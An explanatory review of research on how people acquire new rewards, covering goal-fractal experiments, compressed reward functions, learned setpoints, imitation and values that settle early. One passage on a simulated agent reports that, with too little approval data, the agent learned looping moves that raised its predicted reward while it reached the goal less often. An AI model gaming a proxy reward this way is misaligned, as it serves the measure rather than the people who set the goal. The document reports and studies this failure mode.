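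McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (*Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, 2020) tested whether people can treat an arbitrary goal as a reward. The goals were fractals, abstract patterns that had no meaning for the participants, and each person saw a given fractal only once, as the goal for that moment. People still learned which actions led to the goal fractals, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in the dopamine circuits that also respond to familiar rewards. These signals were more reliable when the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control, had been more active as the person took in the goal.

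However, a reward-like signal may not reflect reward. In most experiments on choice, the most rewarding option is also the one that best fits the task. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated the two by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. Both choices and brain activity then depended mainly on how well an option fitted the task, although separate signals tracked expected reward. Some of the activity in McDougle and colleagues' scans could therefore reflect fit with the task rather than reward.

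### What a new goal costs

In *Human hacks and bugs in the recruitment of reward systems* (2023), Molinaro and Collins tried to find out why people in these experiments learned less well from fractals than from points. Participants had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, each answer produced one of two fractals, which participants had just seen labeled "Goal" and "Nongoal". One group of 90 people got a new pair of fractals on every trial, and another group of 93 kept the same pair throughout. The table shows their average accuracy.

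| Feedback | New fractals on every trial | Same fractals throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Points | 79% | 79% |
| Fractals | 65% | 76% |

If learning is measured as improvement over the 33 percent that guessing would give, people learned about 30 percent less from constantly changing goals than from points, and about 7 percent less from one lasting goal.

Molinaro and Collins considered three causes:

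- **Lapses.** People might forget which fractal was the goal. To check, the experimenters had them press a separate key to "collect" each success. Mistakes were rare, and people who made more of them with fractals than with points did not show a larger gap in learning.
- **Memory load.** Keeping the fractals the same greatly reduced the gap, which suggests that holding a new goal in mind uses up memory needed for learning the keys.
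- **A weaker reward.** Participants rated points as slightly more rewarding than goal fractals (3.60 against 3.41 out of 5 when the fractals stayed the same). In a model of their learning, a changing goal fractal was worth about 0.71 of a point and a lasting one about 0.94, though the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out equal worth.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the extra effort it takes to recognise a fractal than "+1", rather than from a difference in reward. Molinaro and Collins suggest replacing the points with green and red marks to check whether numbers have a special advantage.

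### Compressing a goal into a simple rule

Molinaro and Collins (2025), in *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning*, propose how practice could reduce the demand on memory. A new goal first occupies *working memory*, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about, and the person compares each outcome with it. If the goals stay the same or have something in common, the person can replace them with a short rule, or *compressed reward function*, such as "purple is good". The rule then passes into long-term memory, which frees working memory for learning the keys.

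They tested this with four new experiments and a fresh analysis of the two from 2023.

| What varied in the new experiments | People | Accuracy with goal images |
|---|---|---|
| Number of goal and nongoal pairs in a block (one to four) | 54 | Fell as the number of pairs rose |
| Whether one feature was enough to identify every goal | 51 | 71% if it was, 61% if not (second block of each kind) |
| How often the same pair came back (75%, 50% or 25% of trials) | 51 | 66%, 61% and 64% |
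| Whether an image kept its label | 51 | 61–62% if it did, 55% if it alternated between "Goal" and "Nongoal" |

In the experiment with one to four pairs per block, accuracy fell as blocks contained more pairs, even though people had only one goal to remember on any trial and recognised the goals equally well in every block. This suggests that people were trying to work out a rule for the whole block, because extra pairs should have made no difference if they had simply read the label and then forgotten it.

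But similar images might also have interfered with one another. The second experiment addressed this by using eight simple figures in every block, each with one of two shapes, two colours and two fills. In the easy blocks, a single feature separated the goals from the rest. For example, every goal might be a filled figure. In the hard blocks, people had to consider all three features. Each goal appeared equally often in both, so the higher accuracy in the easy blocks must come from the structure of the goals rather than their number or familiarity.

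Repetition alone did not help when new images kept appearing in the same block. Changing an image's label harmed learning, even though the current label was always correct. An image's meaning on earlier trials evidently affected how well people could use it on the current one, so people do not start completely fresh each time they are told a goal.

In the new analysis of the 2023 data, people with one lasting goal were about as accurate as they were with points by the last two appearances of each picture in a block (92 against 93 percent). People whose goals changed on every trial were still less accurate than with points (82 against 93 percent).

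Molinaro and Collins also measured how quickly people collected their successes. People who collected goal images more slowly than points tended to show a larger gap in learning between the two. A model in which slow collection reduced the learning rate matched people's choices at least as well as one with a separate learning rate for every condition. These results fit the idea that judging outcomes and learning from them compete for the same resources, but the evidence is correlational. A person who finds one block confusing might be slow and inaccurate for that reason alone.

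Nobody has observed the rule moving into long-term memory. Researchers could test this directly by giving people a second task that fills working memory, such as remembering a string of digits. If the rule does move there, the second task should impair learning badly while the goal is new and much less once people have a compressed rule.

The loss in these experiments is small, but participants only pressed keys for an hour, with clear instructions and perfect feedback. Outside the laboratory, people must also work out what counts as success, which makes a simple rule tempting even when it is wrong. Molinaro and Collins connect their results with "value capture", the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's term for people's drift towards simple measures of what they care about. A student who wants to understand history might start by judging each essay on its merits and end up looking only at the grade.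 The grade is easy to recognise and leaves the student more attention for the work, but the student can earn it just as well by memorising the teacher's opinions. Researchers have not yet tested whether compression causes such mistakes.

### Learned setpoints

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that goals that last for years work like hunger. In their account, people have bodily setpoints and learn new ones for things like financial security, moral worth and professional status. Someone who decides to become a lawyer can judge each choice, such as whether to study or go out tonight, by whether it brings her closer to being one, without having to compare every possible future.

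Everyone could have the same rule for rewarding progress toward a target and learn the target from experience, as a young finch learns its target song from a tutor.

Juechems and Summerfield point to taxi drivers who seem to work until they have earned a certain amount, so they go home early on busy days, when another hour would pay best. A driver who wanted to earn as much as possible for the hours worked would work longer on busy days and stop earlier on slow ones. But a daily target could also be a simple way for drivers to plan their day, and busy shifts may be more tiring.

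In one experiment, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants. They were paid for the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. People's choices depended about equally on how many animals they were offered and on which kind they lacked. One brain region responded to how far a choice corrected the imbalance, and another to the imbalance itself. The experiment shows that people can track their distance from a goal of this kind. It is weaker evidence that they acquire such goals by themselves, because the payment rule rewarded balance with money.

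Setpoints do not easily explain how people value wealth. Suppose someone has a setpoint of £20,000 in savings, and we apply the drive-reduction formula from the first section, measuring need in units of £10,000. The first £10,000 gives a reward of 4 − 1 = 3, the second gives 1 − 0 = 1, and the third gives 0 − 1 = −1. A person with £30,000 should therefore want to get rid of some of it, but few people behave like this. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that getting richer does not always reduce the desire for more.

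The setpoint might rise as people become wealthier, since the theory allows a person to base the target on a running average of past experience. But the theory explains nothing if the setpoint is assumed to move whenever behaviour contradicts it. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure the target separately, for example by asking people in advance how much money would be enough, and then see whether their effort drops when they reach it. If most people's effort stayed the same and their stated targets had not moved, that would be evidence against a learned setpoint for money.

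The older version of the theory, which concerns bodily needs, has the same problem with food. Animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and people keep eating dessert when they are full. Juechems and Summerfield accept that some behaviour depends on pleasure alone, regardless of how far the person or animal is from a setpoint.

The proposal also needs an account of how people choose their targets. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, suggest that people choose goals by expected value, much as they choose between other options. A student may want to become a doctor because of the salary and the comforts it would buy, which links the goal to bodily needs. People also tend to return to tasks they have succeeded at. Molinaro and Collins note that the theory could become circular, because goals determine what is valuable and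 value determines which goals people choose. Hume's argument implies that something must supply the first values, and innate needs are one candidate. People can then use others' behaviour as a shortcut, as when someone decides to become a doctor after seeing others pursue that career.

### Wanting what other people want

Rigoli distinguishes several ways other people might change a reward function. The simplest is to give rewards. If parents give a child cake after every good exam result, the result itself may become an acquired reward through the same conditioning that made cues rewarding to rats.

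Rigoli also proposes a separate process, *imitative incentive learning*, in which a person works out what someone else is trying to get and comes to want it too. The learner receives nothing and does not see anyone receive an established reward such as food.

It is hard to show that people come to value what they see others pursue, because people imitate one another for many reasons. In a 1961 experiment by Bandura and colleagues, children who had watched an adult attack a doll were later more aggressive towards it. This does not show that the children had come to value damaging the doll, since they might have copied the movements automatically or hoped to please somebody. Rigoli thinks these two explanations don't cover every case of imitation, because people sometimes reach the same end by different movements and do so when they are alone.

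Later studies run into similar problems:

- In a 2004 study by Aarts and colleagues, reading about a person who was trying to earn money made people pursue money more, but only if they already cared about it. This looks like a reminder of an old goal and not the creation of a new one.
- Garvert and colleagues had people make choices on behalf of a partner whose preferences they learned from feedback. Their own preferences then moved towards the partner's. But the partner's approval could itself have rewarded them for choosing differently.
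- Najar and colleagues found that people favoured a symbol after seeing someone else choose it. The symbols led to money, so people may have concluded that the other person knew which one paid better.

Rigoli's best evidence is a 2008 study by Greer and Singer-Dudek, in which children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer. At first, the discs made no difference to their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, without being able to see what those children were doing to get them. Afterwards, the discs improved their performance on another task.

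Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end in itself, because the children had never seen it lead to any other reward. This goes further than the evidence. A child who sees adults handing discs to other children could suppose that discs are useful for something, or could dislike being left out. Seeing discs being given also doesn't show the children that anyone wants them. In a version of the devaluation test, the experimenter could show the children that discs cannot be exchanged for anything, then let each child work for them alone and unobserved. If the children kept working for weeks, Rigoli's interpretation would be much stronger.

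### Keeping a caregiver's approval after the caregiver leaves

We would expect a child who behaves well only to earn praise to stop when nobody is there to give it. In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) suggest that the child can continue by learning to predict the caregiver's approval and using that prediction as a reward, an idea they tested in a simulation.

The agent moved around a grid of 25 squares with three obstacles and one green square, whose positions kept changing. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. A simulated caregiver was present only for the first 6,000 episodes and gave a reward of 0.4 whenever the agent reached the green square.

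An ordinary learning agent soon stopped going to the green square because, without the caregiver, it did better by staying where it was. A trip of four steps earns 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 when the caregiver is present, but −0.18 when the caregiver is absent.

The other agent had an *internal social reward model*, a second neural network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward for each action in each situation. When the caregiver left, the network's predictions replaced the missing reward. This agent kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed.

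An internal reward learned from a caregiver's approval can help agents in unfamiliar places. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents on grids with one obstacle, then removed the caregiver and moved the agents to grids with five obstacles. Agents that kept learning from the internal reward did better than agents that could only repeat what they had already learned, and about as well as agents that still had a caregiver. Predicting whether one action will win approval is easier than planning a whole route, so the reward model could work on a new grid before the agent's policy did.

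In a further test, the caregiver rewarded the agent for helping someone else. A boulder blocked another player's path, and the agent earned approval only if that player reached the green square. After the caregiver left, the agent with the internal reward kept moving boulders out of the way, while an ordinary agent stopped.

The method failed when the agent had too little experience of approval. With a twelfth of the usual training data, the network made mistakes, and the agent learned to move in loops that scored well by the network's predictions. Its internal reward rose while it reached the green square less often. More approval greatly reduced such errors, and on the original task, each doubling of feedback cut the network's prediction error to about a tenth. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner infer that a learner should become independent when the benefit of further feedback falls below the burden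 it places on the caregiver and the learner.

They describe another possible failure without testing it. A parent would probably praise a child for moving the boulder without waiting for the other player to arrive. An agent that took the praise literally would learn to value moving boulders even when it helped no one. To avoid this, the agent would need some way to tell that the caregiver approved of the action as a means to something else.

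The simulation shows that a learned model of approval is enough to preserve behaviour, but the designers avoided the problem of extinction, which affects acquired rewards in rats, by training the network only on feedback given while the caregiver was present. If the network had kept learning after the caregiver left and treated each silence as zero reward, it would have learned that the green square was worth nothing. A child would similarly need to distinguish the absence of anyone to praise them from a lack of approval. The designers also built in the agent's desire for approval. As with the gosling, whoever is in charge during the learning period can influence the result.

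### Values that settle early

If children keep valuing what their caregivers approved of, their values should change little after they grow up. Rigoli cites a large body of research which suggests that people acquire most of their ethical values in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults. He infers that people may gain new rewards and lose old ones less often as they age, except perhaps when their lives change radically.

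An adult's values may stay stable even if their reward function can still change. Most adults live among people who share their values and continue to approve of them, so the original rewards never quite disappear. Adults also choose friends and jobs partly to suit their values. To find out whether the reward function has stopped changing or the surroundings are keeping the values stable, researchers would have to follow people into surroundings where nobody rewards their old values and see how long the values last. Researchers would also need to know whether people acted on those values in private, since someone can still endorse honesty in a questionnaire after they stop caring about it.

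Ethical values are also more abstract than a light or a plastic disc. Rigoli speculates that people generalise from particular rewards. A person who has won approval for attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents might conclude that "respecting tradition" is what matters, and then pursue it in new situations. This would be a compressed reward function on a much larger scale. If Rigoli is right, a person could keep a value after losing any one of the rewards that produced it.

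### Whether a told goal is a reward or a means to one

A participant may try to produce the goal fractal to please the experimenter, feel capable or relieve boredom, without caring about the fractal itself. Rigoli therefore avoids the word "goal" and asks whether an outcome is an *end*, something valued in itself. He says research has yet to show that an instruction can create an end. Even if it can, he suspects that the instruction works through approval or imitation of the person who gave it.

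In *When 0 is good* (2025), Pan, Molinaro and Collins told 90 people to treat "+0" as the goal in some blocks and "+1" in others. People normally regard "+0" as a failure, but they still reached 77 percent accuracy when it was the goal, compared with 83 percent for "+1". The gap narrowed with practice.

Pan and colleagues then compared several models of how people had learned. The best one combined working memory with a habit process that strengthens whatever response a person makes to a picture, whether or not it succeeds. Models that used gradual learning from reward did worse, partly because people tended to repeat their mistakes. People relied less on working memory when the goal was "+0", probably because remembering such an odd goal took up some of it.

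On this account, people used the goal outcome to learn which key to remember, and neither "+0" nor "+1" trained them as food trains a rat. But the result may depend on the task. Every correct answer in Pan and colleagues' experiment produced the goal, so one success was enough to identify the right key. In McDougle and colleagues' experiment, the feedback was partly random, so people had to combine many outcomes. Gradual learning from reward is more useful there, which may be why the scans showed reward-like signals.

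Some evidence also suggests that goals people are given become attractive in themselves. In Molinaro and Collins's experiment, the people who kept one pair of fractals had no preference between them before the instructions. By the end, they rated the goal fractal 0.65 points higher than the other on a five-point scale. However, they still knew which fractal was the goal, and it had accompanied every success, so the rating may reflect a memory of doing well or a wish to give the expected answer.

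An adapted devaluation test could settle this. After the task, the experimenter would tell participants that the fractals no longer matter and leave them alone with two new keys that only display fractals. One would show the old goal fractal, and the other would show a fractal they had seen just as often but never as a goal. If participants still preferred the first key, in private and weeks later, they would have acquired a new reward from an instruction, because someone who had wanted only the experimenter's approval would have no reason to prefer it.
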